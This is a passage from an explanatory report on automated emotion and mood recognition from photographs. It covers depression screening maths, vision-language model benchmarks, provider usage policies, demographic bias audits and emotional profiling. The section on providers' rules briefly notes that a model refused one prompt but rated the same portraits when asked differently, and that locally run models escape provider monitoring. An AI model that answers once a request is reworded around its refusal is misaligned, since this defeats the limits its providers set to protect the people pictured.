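MoodCapture's pictures are also very different from the photos people post. In MoodCapture, 95 per cent were taken indoors, 96 per cent showed one person and 96 per cent were taken from a low angle, as happens when someone looks down at a phone. The app took them several times a day, whether or not anything was going on, and recorded the person's symptoms at the same moment. People post photos when they have something to show, sometimes months after taking them.

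Nepal and colleagues chose candid pictures because self-presentation affects what people put on social media. Their participants' comments suggest that this effect could be strong. About 38 per cent were uncomfortable with the automatic photos, and one wrote, "I am very uncomfortable with my appearance when I'm depressed." Someone who feels that way is unlikely to post a selfie on a bad day, so the pictures that would reveal most about depression may never be posted.

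### Smiles and later life

In 2012, Seder and Oishi reported that students who smiled more intensely in a single Facebook profile picture from their first semester at university were more satisfied with their lives about three and a half years later. A habit of smiling may be associated with well-being, for instance because sociable people smile more and have more friends. The photo could then predict later satisfaction even if the smile didn't show how the student felt at the time. In the equation above, b would carry some information about s.

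The samples were small, though, so the size of the link is very uncertain. A similar claim about smiles has already failed a larger test. In 2010, Abel and Kruger reported that baseball players with big smiles in their official photographs had lived longer than those who didn't smile. In 2018, Dufner and colleagues repeated the analysis with almost the same players and then with a larger group, using both human and software ratings of the smiles. Once they accounted for the players' birth years, smiling no longer predicted lifespan.

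### How many of the people flagged would be depressed?

A screening program would run on large numbers of people, most of whom aren't depressed. Suppose that 10 per cent of them are, and that the program has 70 per cent sensitivity (another name for recall) and 70 per cent specificity. Out of 1,000 people, it flags 70 of the 100 who are depressed and 270 of the 900 who aren't. Only 70 of the 340 people it flags are depressed, or about 21 per cent. In general,

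$$P(\text{depressed} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

where p is the base rate, meaning how common depression is in the group. The table applies the formula to other error rates, with the base rate still at 10 per cent. Guntuku and colleagues cite the figures for the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question form, as minimums.

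| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged per 1,000 | Share of those who are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reece and Danforth's main model | 70% | 48% | 540 | 13% |
| Program in the example | 70% | 70% | 340 | 21% |
| PHQ-9 questionnaire | 80% | 90% | 170 | 47% |
| Campbell's lower threshold | 90% | 90% | 180 | 50% |
| Campbell's higher threshold | 95% | 95% | 140 | 68% |

The first row favours photo screening because it treats results for days as results for people. The last two rows assume that Campbell's accuracy figures apply equally to depressed and healthy people. A lower base rate makes every row worse. Sadeghi and colleagues report that more than 280 million people worldwide have depression, or roughly 3.5 per cent of the population. At that rate, about 8 per cent of the people flagged by the program in the example would be depressed.

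A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful if it leads only to a closer look. In the example, 10 per cent of all the people are depressed, compared with 21 per cent of those flagged and about 5 per cent of those not flagged. Guntuku and colleagues imagine using a screening program to pick out people for a proper assessment and offers of support.

Research has found that only 13 to 49 per cent of people with depression get even minimally adequate treatment. Stigma, poor screening and the cost of care have been blamed. Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on the MoodCapture app, says people spend on average less than 1 per cent of their lives with a clinician, while their symptoms rise and fall between visits. He would have the app suggest a walk or a call to a friend rather than announce a diagnosis, since telling people that something is wrong with them can make things worse. Reece and Danforth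 add that analysing photos is cheap, which matters most in countries with few mental health services.

But filling in a questionnaire takes only a few minutes. If the 340 people flagged in the example all filled in the PHQ-9, and its errors were independent of the program's, it would identify 56 people who are depressed and wrongly flag 27 who aren't. Giving the PHQ-9 to all 1,000 people at the start would find 80 of the 100 depressed people instead of 56.

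Photo screening could therefore be most useful for people who would never fill in a form. Some of them haven't thought of it or don't realise they are ill, and might welcome a suggestion. Others would refuse if asked, as 43 per cent of Reece and Danforth's candidates did, and screening them anyway would mean doing so without their consent.

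## Do vision-language models read faces better?

The programs in the studies so far needed labelled training pictures and usually a researcher or developer to run them. People can use a vision-language model without either, so a colleague of the woman on the beach could upload her photo to a chatbot, ask how she was feeling, and get an answer in seconds.

The model cuts the picture into patches, converts them into lists of numbers and processes these together with the words of the question. It then calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It needs no special training on emotions because it has learned from huge numbers of web pictures and the text that came with them.

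An expression model usually discards everything except the face. A vision-language model also processes the beach, the friend's arm and any caption the colleague pastes in. If she wrote "Last day before my operation", the model's answer may change. The model also doesn't have to choose from a list of seven or eight emotions. It might describe her as "relaxed, perhaps a little tired", which suits a mixed expression better than "happiness 0.93". But free descriptions are hard to score, since "relaxed" and "content" could both be right, so most tests still give the model a fixed list.

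### Forty emotions on generated faces

One of the most detailed tests, *EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025), uses AI-generated portraits. Its 40 categories, drawn from a handbook of emotion research, include elation, gratitude, envy, fatigue and intoxication. The researchers varied gender, age and ethnicity in their instructions to the image generators. One instruction was for a close-up of a 30-year-old Black man "who seems to genuinely experience lighthearted fun". People then screened out images with ambiguous expressions.

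The benchmark has 2,500 of these portraits. Four psychology experts rated each one for all 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7 (as strong as possible). The benchmark uses their ratings as the ground truth, rather than the emotion named in the instruction.

The researchers measured agreement between two raters with weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, E_{ij}}$$

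Here O_ij is the share of portraits that one rater scored i and the other scored j, and E_ij is the share we would expect if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. Ratings of 5 and 3 add a penalty of 4, and ratings of 7 and 0 add 49. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

The experts' average agreement was only 0.20. They agreed fairly well about elation and amusement, but no better than chance about interest and concentration, which may not have recognisable facial expressions.

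Schuhmann and colleagues tested general models available in early 2025, including versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o. A few did moderately well, but the researchers concluded that, on average, the models were not reliably better than random guessing. They also trained a specialised model on other generated portraits, and it agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

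### Reading probabilities instead of words

Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues traced much of the poor result to how the test asked its questions (*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, October 2026). One of the test's two prompts required ratings for exactly 25 emotions per face, while the experts marked about eight on average. A model that detected three emotions had to add 22 more, and most of those counted against it.

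Gemini 2.5 Flash answered both prompts for the same portraits, so the original results include a direct comparison. On the five emotions that the experts agreed on most (elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude), its kappa was -0.001 with the quota of 25 and 0.432 with the other prompt. The other prompt also included worked examples, so the quota may not explain the whole difference.

Hallmen and colleagues then tested eleven other models on the same portraits, with a new way of asking for and scoring the answers:

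1. They asked a separate question about each emotion, in the form "Does this face express X?", instead of requesting one list of ratings.
2. They ignored the printed answer and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its first word. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.30, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30), or 0.67.
3. For each emotion, they ranked the portraits by this score and converted the ranks into ratings from 0 to 7, using each rating about as often as the experts did. They worked out the conversion on half of the portraits and applied it to the other half.
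4. They calculated kappa between the converted ratings and each expert's ratings, and averaged the results.

Three of the four experts saw some elation in one portrait, but one model left elation out of its written ratings. When the researchers asked about elation separately, the model gave "yes" a probability of only 0.011, so its written answer would have been "no". But that probability was higher than the model's score for 84 per cent of the other portraits. If 80 per cent of the experts' elation ratings were 0, for example, the conversion would put this portrait just above 0.

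These are the results for the five emotions:

| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Eleven general models, written ratings | 0.425 |
| One expert with another | 0.468 |
| Eleven general models, probability of "yes" | 0.553 |
| Specialised model (smaller version) | 0.555 |
| Average of three experts with the fourth | 0.563 |

With the new method, all eleven models agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did. This was also true across all 40 emotions, where agreement between experts was 0.202.

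That doesn't make the models better than experts at reading faces. As with AffectNet's annotators, a model can agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other just by predicting the typical rating. Averaging three experts' ratings removes some of their individual quirks, and only one of the eleven models was clearly better than that average.

About half of the improvement came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the other half from using the probability instead of the printed answer. The conversion to ratings also matters, because without it the models' average was only 0.415, below the agreement between two experts. When Hallmen and colleagues put one expert's ratings through the same conversion, that expert's agreement with the others was 0.476, so the conversion doesn't simply inflate every score. But it requires a set of pictures that experts have already rated,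 and nobody has one for a stranger's holiday photos.

Printed yes-or-no answers did worse than the written lists, with a kappa of 0.362. The models' internal probabilities therefore contain more information about perceived emotion than the 2025 results suggested, but the colleague who asks the chatbot "Is she happy?" sees only the printed reply and gets little of that information.

### From generated portraits to photographs

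EmoNet-Face uses generated faces, which have no feelings behind them, so it can measure only perceived emotion. A perfect score would not be evidence that a model can tell what a real person felt. Hallmen and colleagues state that their results concern observers' ratings.

The portraits may also be easier to read than snapshots. They were generated to show recognisable expressions, and the screeners removed unclear ones. Image generators and vision-language models probably learned from similar web pictures and captions, so they may share conventions about what an emotion such as gratitude looks like.

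Hallmen and colleagues also tested their method on FACES, a collection of 2,052 photographs of 171 people posing six expressions. Choosing the expression with the highest probability of "yes" was on average only three percentage points more accurate than using written answers, and it was less accurate for two models. When they left out neutral faces, the ten models with usable written answers did slightly worse on average with the new method. FACES has one correct answer per picture, so it doesn't test the graded ratings that produced much of the improvement on the portraits. Still, the large improvement has so far appeared only on generated faces.

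Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. The eleven in the re-analysis have between 1.3 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. Newer and larger models may do better, but that isn't certain. In *MVEI & EmObserver*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 32 models judge whether statements about the emotions a picture evokes were correct. Performance didn't consistently improve with a model's size or how recent it was.

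### Rare emotions become common ones

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, April 2026) examines why these models make mistakes. The test used short video clips, with the same number for each emotion. The vision-language models did worse than specialised video classifiers and tended to mistake rare emotions for common ones.

The researchers suspect that this comes from the models' training text, where happiness appears far more often than contempt. Because the training data are secret, the researchers instead counted how often the names of eleven emotions appear in Google's collection of scanned English books. The more common the word, the better the models recognised the emotion, with a correlation of .79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and .80 for Qwen2.5-VL.

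Eleven data points are not many, and emotions with rare names, such as helplessness, may also be harder to see. Two specialised classifiers that had learned from clips instead of web text had the same difficulty. One had an F1 score of 0.70 for happiness and 0.18 for contempt. Agarwal and colleagues blame the uneven mix of emotions in its training clips, but contempt may also be hard to recognise. They report that further training on a balanced set of clips helped a general model, which is better evidence that the mix matters.

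The other cause they identify is timing. The models process only a few frames from each clip and can miss an expression that lasts a quarter of a second. Reordering the frames barely changed accuracy, so the models apparently made little use of movement. Timing doesn't affect a posted photo, but the problem with rare emotions probably does. In *InsightVQA*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem when labelling 351,165 still images. General models answered "neutral" or "contentment" so often that the researchers used specialised models instead.

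A model with an open vocabulary can therefore be less varied in practice than the choice of words suggests.

### The scene as evidence

Context often changes what people see in a face, and it can be a better guide than the face to what someone felt. A model that processes the whole picture might therefore have an advantage over one that gets only a cropped face.

*AICA-Bench* (She, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 8,086 images from nine collections, many of which include scenes as well as people. On questions about which emotion an image involves, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average F1 score among the leading models, at 68.7 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 64.9. These scores combine two tasks, naming the emotion that people in the picture display and predicting the emotion viewers would feel, so they aren't accuracy figures for faces. The difference matters because models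 can be very good at predicting viewers' emotions. In the study by Nowicki and colleagues, five models' estimates of how much fear a picture would cause had an average correlation of .93 with people's ratings on one collection.

To test how much the models depend on faces, She and colleagues covered the faces in 500 images, keeping only those in which a person could still work out the emotion from the scene or the action. The F1 score fell by 11.1 per cent, and the researchers conclude that models rely too heavily on faces. But most of the score remained, so the result is at least as good evidence that models use other cues, such as posture and setting. Some of the remaining score may also come from guessing common emotions.

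About 72 per cent of the mistakes in AICA-Bench concerned intensity, such as answering "contentment" for amusement, and only 28 per cent confused positive emotions with negative ones. That may be good enough for sorting pictures into cheerful and gloomy, but it would do little to distinguish holiday photos from one another, since nearly all of them would be classed as cheerful.

The setting helps a model mainly by suggesting what people usually feel there. At a wedding, "happy" is usually a good guess. But it is wrong for a guest who is smiling for the photographer just after a breakup, and the confetti and champagne make the model more likely to guess it anyway. A caption can correct the error if it describes the person's feelings, but people choose captions for the same audience they smile for.

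### No test against what people felt

No published test appears to compare current vision-language models' answers about photographs with what the people in them said they felt. All the results on faces above use observers' judgements or posed expressions as the correct answer, so they can't show whether the extra context makes the models better at inferring felt emotion.

The closest recent evidence comes from speech. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tested how well audio and language models predict speakers' reports of their own emotions. Some of the audio models had been trained on other people's labels. The study measured agreement with a concordance correlation, which is 1 only if the predictions match the reports exactly. The correlation was about 0 for activation (much the same as arousal) and about 0.3 for valence.

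The exception was speech about things that mattered to the speaker, for which agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. In comparisons at the same level of personal significance, language models predicted self-reported valence better than an audio model did. People's words about something important may reveal how they feel about it, even if their tone of voice doesn't. A long, personal caption might help a model in the same way, but a photo with no caption gives it no words. Only a test on photographs could show whether the face or the scene makes up for the missing words.

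### What the providers' rules allow

Companies that offer these models set rules for their use. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of five providers in November 2025 and found that they varied a lot in how strict and specific they were. The rules on inferring emotions vary just as much.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has one of the broadest bans, prohibiting building or supporting "emotional recognition systems or techniques" that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban isn't limited to particular places, but it doesn't cover analysis that people have agreed to, such as by an app they signed up for. It appears in a section on surveillance and law enforcement, and it is unclear whether asking one question about a friend's photo counts as using a "technique".

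OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit inferring a person's emotions only in workplaces and educational settings, again with an exception for medical or safety reasons. An OpenAI help page on practices banned by the European Union's AI Act lists the same two settings, which is probably where the wording comes from. The rule would seem to cover a boss who analyses an employee's holiday photos to judge her mood at work, but it might not cover a former boyfriend who does so out of curiosity, though other clauses could apply to him. The policies also forbid profiling people's private or sensitive information without their permission, and classifying people by their personal traits or biometric data.

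Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), the general policy for its AI products, forbids using personal data or biometrics without the consent the law requires, and tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It doesn't mention emotions, so whether someone may use Google's models to analyse the beach photo depends largely on the law.

One version of Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services is the most specific about faces. It prohibits attempts to infer emotional states, such as anger, happiness and sadness, from facial expressions or movements. However, its separate ban on inferring sensitive attributes makes an exception for the position of the mouth, "e.g., smile or frown". A developer could apparently report that the woman is smiling, which is a displayed expression, but not that she is happy, which is a felt emotion.

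Such rules don't necessarily stop a model from answering. In the tests by Schuhmann and colleagues, GPT-4o refused one of the two prompts but rated the same portraits when given the other. Providers can monitor requests to their own services and suspend accounts, but they may not be able to tell whether the person in a photo agreed to the analysis. They have even less control over downloadable models. Hallmen and colleagues ran all eleven of their models on their own computers, so no provider received the pictures or could have blocked the questions.

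## Whose faces are misread most often?

The accuracy figures given so far are averages over everyone in a test. A program can read 75 per cent of faces correctly overall and still misread one group much more often than another.

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) tested whether emotion-recognition software scores Black and white men differently. Rhue ran 400 official portraits of professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season through Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The players were similar in age, build and clothing, and all faced the camera. On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous, Rhue writes in *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test* (The Conversation).

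Black players might have smiled less, so Rhue also compared players with similar smiles. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, a smile score of 48.7 out of 100 and Gordon Hayward, who is white, 48.1. Yet it rated Collison 39.2 per cent happy and 27 per cent angry, and Hayward 59.7 per cent happy and 0.13 per cent angry. Across the portraits, Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players at every level of smiling. Microsoft's service scored Black players as more contemptuous when expressions were ambiguous, but this gap disappeared as the smiles widened.

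This control depends on the accuracy of the smile scores, which in the example came from Face++ itself. If a Black player had to smile more broadly to score 48, the matched players weren't smiling equally, and the true bias would be even larger. Matching on smiles also leaves out the rest of the face. Collison may have lowered his brows, for instance, though that can't explain the average gap unless Black players did so more often. Both services have changed since 2018, and Microsoft has withdrawn its emotion scores, so these results describe earlier systems.

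### When is a gap in scores an error?

In the Italian profile pictures that Marengo and colleagues collected, Microsoft's program gave men an average happiness score of .39 and women .65. Face++ produced nearly the same gap, with .33 for men and .57 for women. The women may have smiled more in the pictures they chose, in which case an accurate program would also produce a gap.

Some of the gap could still be error. Albohn and Adams (2020), in *Everyday Beliefs About Emotion Perceptually Derived From Neutral Facial Appearance*, cite research suggesting that men's faces tend to resemble angry expressions even at rest, because of features such as lower brows and thinner lips, while women's tend to resemble happy ones. Nobody labelled the expressions in the profile pictures, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from smiling and how much from face shape.

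Researchers use several definitions of fairness, and two of them give different answers here. Suppose a program labels each face as smiling or not smiling:

- **Equal error rates** means that the program finds the same share of real smiles in each group and wrongly reports smiles on the same share of unsmiling faces. Researchers call this equalized odds.
- **Equal average scores** means that the same share of each group gets the label "smiling", whether or not the label is right. This is known as demographic parity.

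In an invented example, women smile in 70 per cent of their photos and men in 40 per cent. For both groups, the program detects 90 per cent of the smiles and wrongly reports a smile in 10 per cent of the photos without one.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 100 | 100 |
| Really smiling | 70 | 40 |
| Smiles the program finds | 63 | 36 |
| Smiles it wrongly reports | 3 | 6 |
| Total labelled "smiling" | 66 | 42 |

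The error rates are equal, but the averages are 66 and 42 per cent. In general, if t is the share of smiles the program finds, f is the share of unsmiling faces it gets wrong, and s is the share of each group that is smiling, the gap between the averages is

$$(t - f)(s_{\text{women}} - s_{\text{men}})$$

which here is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. The gap disappears only if both groups smile equally often or if t equals f, which would make the label useless. To raise the men's total to 66, the program would have to call 24 more men smiling. It has missed only four smiles, so at least 20 of the new labels would be wrong.

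Expecting equal average predictions across groups makes sense when the groups can't really differ. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) applies this measure to picture captions, changing the gender of the person described and checking whether the predicted emotion changes. In people's own photos, men and women may really display different expressions, so unequal averages may not be a sign of bias.

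Equal error rates allow for such differences, but they require correct labels. If annotators see anger in neutral Black faces, a program that copies them could have equal error rates when judged against their labels. Rhue's approach falls between the two measures because it compares average scores among people with similar smiles.

### Newer audits

Khan and Stinson tested two research models, one trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet. They ran both on FairFace, a collection of photos with roughly equal numbers of people from seven racial groups, as judged by observers. They then checked a sample of the results to see how many of the faces labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted were in fact smiling or neutral.

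| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 72.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83.4% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89.1% |

About 44 per cent of the negative labels on white faces went to people who were neither smiling nor neutral, compared with 16 per cent for Black faces and 11 per cent for Indian faces. The share of neutral faces was also much higher for Middle Eastern faces than for white ones, but the share of smiling faces wasn't significantly different.

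Khan and Stinson assume that an unbiased model would produce the same shares for every group, which is true only if the groups display the same mix of expressions. In the invented example, 7 of the 34 women labelled "not smiling" are really smiling (21 per cent), compared with 4 of the 58 men (7 per cent), although the error rates are identical. The audit is good evidence that negative labels on non-white faces in such pictures deserve less trust, but it doesn't measure how likely a smiling Black person is to get a negative label.

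In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025) compared error rates using seven models and four collections of web pictures. Averaged over seven expressions, the gap in recall between racial groups was 12 to 15 points, depending on the model. It was 4 to 8 points for gender and 2 to 5 for age. More accurate models weren't necessarily fairer. ViT, a general transformer, was more accurate than an older ResNet (59.2 against 54.7 per cent), but it had the worst overall bias score of the seven models, while the ResNet had the best.

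The researchers used a program called DeepFace to classify people by race. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports that DeepFace was only 68 per cent accurate on FairFace. Hosseini and colleagues argue that DeepFace's mistakes affect all groups equally. Putting people in the wrong group would usually make the gaps between groups look smaller, so the real gaps may be larger.

### Vision-language models

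In *From Bias to Balance*, Chhua, Hathalia and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models, on three collections of posed photos. One collection showed Asian and Hispanic people only with neutral expressions. Neutral faces were the easiest to recognise, which inflates those groups' accuracy. The table therefore also includes average recall, which was calculated from the published results and gives all seven expressions equal weight.

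| Group | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, average recall | Gemini, accuracy | Gemini, average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 76.2% | 64.4% | 77.9% | 64.8% |
| Black | 81.1% | 75.5% | 80.2% | 73.3% |
| Hispanic | 84.5% | 78.4% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
| White | 77.1% | 69.1% | 74.1% | 63.3% |

Chhua and colleagues conclude that the models misclassified Black women most often, but these figures show no overall disadvantage for Black people. The models were least accurate on Asian and white faces. GPT-4o recognised fear in 16 per cent of frightened Asian faces and 58 per cent of frightened Black ones.

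High recall can also hide a bias. GPT-4o recognised 78 per cent of the angry Black faces and 58 per cent of the angry Asian ones. A model that tends to label Black faces as angry would correctly identify more of the angry ones, but it would also mislabel more of the others as angry, and recall doesn't measure those errors.

Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, looked for stereotypes more directly. They showed four smaller models 400 neutral faces and asked what each person would feel in situations such as learning that a friend had spread rumours about them. The models attributed anger to Black people more often than to other groups, and most often to those with the darkest skin. The differences were smallest when the models were given only the photo, and largest when the question stated the person's race without a photo. A caption that mentions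 someone's race might therefore affect a model's answer more than the face does.

The gap between models' errors for men and women varies by model. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) compared models' emotion scores for recorded speakers with human ratings. The gap ranged from 0.011 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 0.08 for Qwen 3 Omni Instruct, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model can treat groups equally and still make unsound inferences. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) asked eight vision-language models questions about faces in the contexts of hiring, law and healthcare. The main problem was that models inferred things a face can't show, such as qualifications or illness, rather than that they treated groups unequally. The worst model did this on 99 per cent of the questions that couldn't be answered from the picture. The questions weren't about emotions,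 but a model that guesses people's feelings from posed smiles could have the same problem, even if it treated every group equally.

### Where the differences come from

Hosseini and colleagues estimate that 59 per cent of the faces in their four collections of training pictures are white, 8 per cent Black and 2 per cent Indian. In Khan and Stinson's samples from AffectNet and RAF-DB, only 4 per cent of the people were in the darkest of three skin-tone groups. Networks are trained to reduce their total error, and mistakes on a small group add little to that total. But a shortage of examples doesn't explain why networks that misread Black faces so often label them angry or contemptuous.

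Annotators' stereotypes could explain the direction of the mistakes. Khan and Stinson cite research that found people judged expressions more negatively when they saw someone as racially different from themselves, and were more likely to see anger in Black children than in white children. A network trained on such judgements would learn them as correct answers. Khan and Stinson wanted to check the labels in AffectNet and RAF-DB for this bias, but their samples contained too few dark-skinned people.

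**Differences in posing.** People also differ in how they smile for a camera. *Reading Smiles* tested vision-language models on AffectNet pictures sorted by whether the person's teeth were visible. A later version of the study, by a team including Mallol-Ragolta and Schuller, found that all ten models did worse when the teeth weren't visible. If people in one group usually smile with their mouths closed, such models will misread them more often, even if no annotator held a stereotype about them.

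### Expressions across cultures

Srinivasan and Martinez (2018), in *Cross-Cultural and Cultural-Specific Production and Perception of Facial Expressions of Emotion*, studied which expressions different cultures share. They searched the web for 821 emotion words in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Farsi and Russian, using search engines in countries where those languages are spoken, and collected about 7.2 million images of faces. Software checked each face for 14 action units, which can combine in 16,384 ways.

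Srinivasan and Martinez found only 35 facial expressions that appeared in at least 100 images from every language group. Another eight reached that number in some groups but not all. They then asked 30 people from each group to describe the 35 shared expressions in their own words. For 34 of them, the most common answer was the same in all five groups, but agreement ranged from 22 per cent for one expression to 89 per cent for another. The researchers conclude that software might be good enough for searching a photo album but not for use in court.

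The study supports the idea that cultures share many expressions, but it gives little evidence of how often people use them, which is what display rules affect. An expression could be ten times as common in one language group as in another and still count as shared. Seven of the eight less widely shared expressions appeared in the English-language group, which fits earlier research suggesting that Americans are more facially expressive than people elsewhere. A program trained mostly on expressive faces may label a reserved person's slight smile as neutral. Even if it recognises the smile, it may misjudge what it means, because a smile may be better evidence of happiness where people don't routinely smile for photos.

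### Age and disability

Kim, Bryant and colleagues (*Age Bias in Emotion Detection*) tested four emotion-recognition systems on young, middle-aged and older adults. *AI revolution in healthcare and medicine and the (re-)emergence of inequalities* reports that all four were least accurate on the older adults. Amazon's system was correct for 89 per cent of the young adults, 85 per cent of the middle-aged and 68 per cent of those aged 69 to 80. Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (*Female, white, 27?*, 2022) found that age produced the strongest bias in two research models, whose accuracy fell sharply for people over 34.

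Hosseini and colleagues found the smallest gaps for age, but only about 1 per cent of the faces in their collections belonged to people over 54, so they mostly compared young adults with the middle-aged.

An older face can look more negative even at rest. Albohn and Adams ran FaceReader on 878 neutral faces, scoring each from -1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Older adults averaged -0.051 and younger ones 0.000, a small difference, with age accounting for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. Students with an average age of 19 also expected the older people to feel more anger and disgust, though not more sadness. In *Facial age affects emotional expression decoding*, Fölster, Hess and Werheid (2014) attribute people's difficulty with older faces partly to wrinkles and partly to negative attitudes towards old age. A program trained on young annotators' labels could reproduce errors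 from both causes.

The effect of age may be weaker for action units, which require less interpretation than emotion words. In *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain*, FaceReader's precision in detecting action units was slightly lower for older faces, but the other measures of its accuracy showed no age bias.

None of these audits reports separate error rates for people with facial paralysis or autism, but there are reasons to expect misreadings. Someone with paralysis on one side of the face may raise only one corner of the mouth when smiling, which is also the textbook expression of contempt. An autistic person's expressions may differ from those annotators expect, and a program trained on the annotators' labels could repeat their mistakes.

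## Who builds emotional profiles from photographs, and what are they used for?

An emotional profile is a stored record of emotions or moods attributed to an identifiable person. It can outlast the photos it was based on and be shared with people who never saw them. Companies have described many such profiles in patents, but the documented uses are fewer and mostly less intrusive.

### How a profile is made

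A profiler first needs access to people's photos. A social network already has its users' pictures, and other companies can request some of them through the network's programming interface. Sotrender, which sells social-media analytics, warns its customers that Instagram's interface gives access only to business accounts, so they could get a beach hotel's photos but not those a guest posts from a personal account. An app can also ask its users for permission to read their pictures.

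Companies can scrape photos, or copy them automatically from public web pages, without the social network's cooperation. By early 2020 the American company Clearview AI had copied more than three billion photos from Facebook, YouTube and other sites. Clearview uses them to identify people for the police, not to score their emotions, but it showed that a small company can collect posted faces on this scale.

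The profiler then has to link each face to a person, using the account name or matching the face to a known picture of the account holder. The profiler also has to score each face with an expression model.

The profiler then adds the time and place, taken from the post's date, a location tag or data stored in the picture file. A profiler can also add the caption and other people's reactions. Yang and colleagues (2014) inferred Flickr users' emotions from their images and their friends' comments, which improved the F1 score by 37.4 per cent. About half of the improvement came from interactions between the closest 1 per cent of friends.

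Finally, the program stores the results, usually in a shorter form. Here is an invented example, in which it keeps one happiness score for each of the last ten photos on the woman's account:

| Posted | Photo | Happiness score | What was really going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | New Year's party | 0.96 | She was happy |
| 25 January | Ski slope | 0.91 | She was happy |
| 14 February | Dinner with a friend | 0.94 | She was happy |
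| 27 February | Birthday cake | 0.95 | She was happy |
| 9 March | New portrait for work | 0.22 | Her firm likes serious faces |
| 28 March | Finish line of a race | 0.08 | She was exhausted and delighted |
| 19 April | Family lunch | 0.15 | The face is her sister's |
| 11 May | Picnic | 0.31 | She was squinting into the sun |
| 2 June | Old school photo | 0.12 | She was nine years old |
| 20 June | Beach | 0.93 | She had just quarrelled about the hotel |

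Her average score is 0.94 for the first four photos and 0.30 for the other six. If the program reports any drop of more than half, it will store "low mood since March".

The five low scores have different causes. The work portrait's score was reasonable, since she wasn't smiling, and the program's only mistake was treating a missing smile as a low mood. It matched the wrong face at the family lunch, misread the squint and used the wrong date for the school photo. She did look pained at the finish line, but that wasn't how she felt. The only photo from a bad moment got one of the highest scores.

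Someone who receives only the summary can't see any of this. The summary might still exist even if the woman deleted all ten photos.

Such a run of low scores can also happen by chance. Suppose each photo of a contented person has a 30 per cent chance of a low score, independently of the others. The probability of at least five low scores in six photos is

$$6 \times 0.3^5 \times 0.7 + 0.3^6 \approx 0.011$$

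or 1.1 per cent. A company that profiled a million contented people would wrongly find a low mood in about 11,000 of them. It would find even more if the program could choose the month in which the low mood supposedly began.

### Documented uses

Researchers have scored the emotions on faces in posted photographs for over a decade, mostly to compare groups. The Selfiecity project collected 3,840 selfies posted on Instagram in six cities, including Bangkok, Berlin and São Paulo. Software rated each selfie for seven "moods", such as happy, angry and calm. *Selfie-Takers Prefer Left Cheeks* (Manovich, Ferrari and Bruno, 2017) used these scores to test whether people show more emotion on one side of the face. Negative expressions were slightly stronger in selfies that showed more of the left cheek.

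Manovich and colleagues had to remove 269 of the images, or 7 per cent, because they weren't selfies. Some showed several people, and others contained only something that looked like a face, such as a smiley. A few such mistakes barely change an average over thousands of pictures, but they can badly distort a profile based on ten.

In 2019 Yuhao Kang and colleagues ranked 80 tourist attractions by how happy people looked there, using more than two million faces from photos tagged with a location. How happy people look in these photos may depend as much on who takes photos at a place, and why, as on how much visitors enjoy it.

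Marketers use expression models to study what brands and public figures post. Sotrender's program finds the faces in a picture and assigns each face one of eight labels. The company has run it on Elon Musk's and Richard Branson's Instagram posts, and suggests that customers compare the labels with likes, comments and shares to see whether happy or surprised faces attract more attention. Followers react to the expression they see, so this use doesn't depend on what Branson felt.

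Sotrender advertises that its model has "96% of the accuracy as the state-of-the-art models", which is easy to misread as 96 per cent accuracy. The model uses the same eight labels as AffectNet, on which the best model scores 68.5 per cent, and 96 per cent of that would be about 66 per cent.

MediaPost's *Research Finds Images In Social Media Posts Reflect Another Ad Targeting Option* describes a Penn State study that used text analysis and facial recognition, and found that nearly half of the photos teenagers post reflect a mood or emotion. Using ordinary people's photos to choose which adverts they see is only MediaPost's suggestion.

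### What companies still sell

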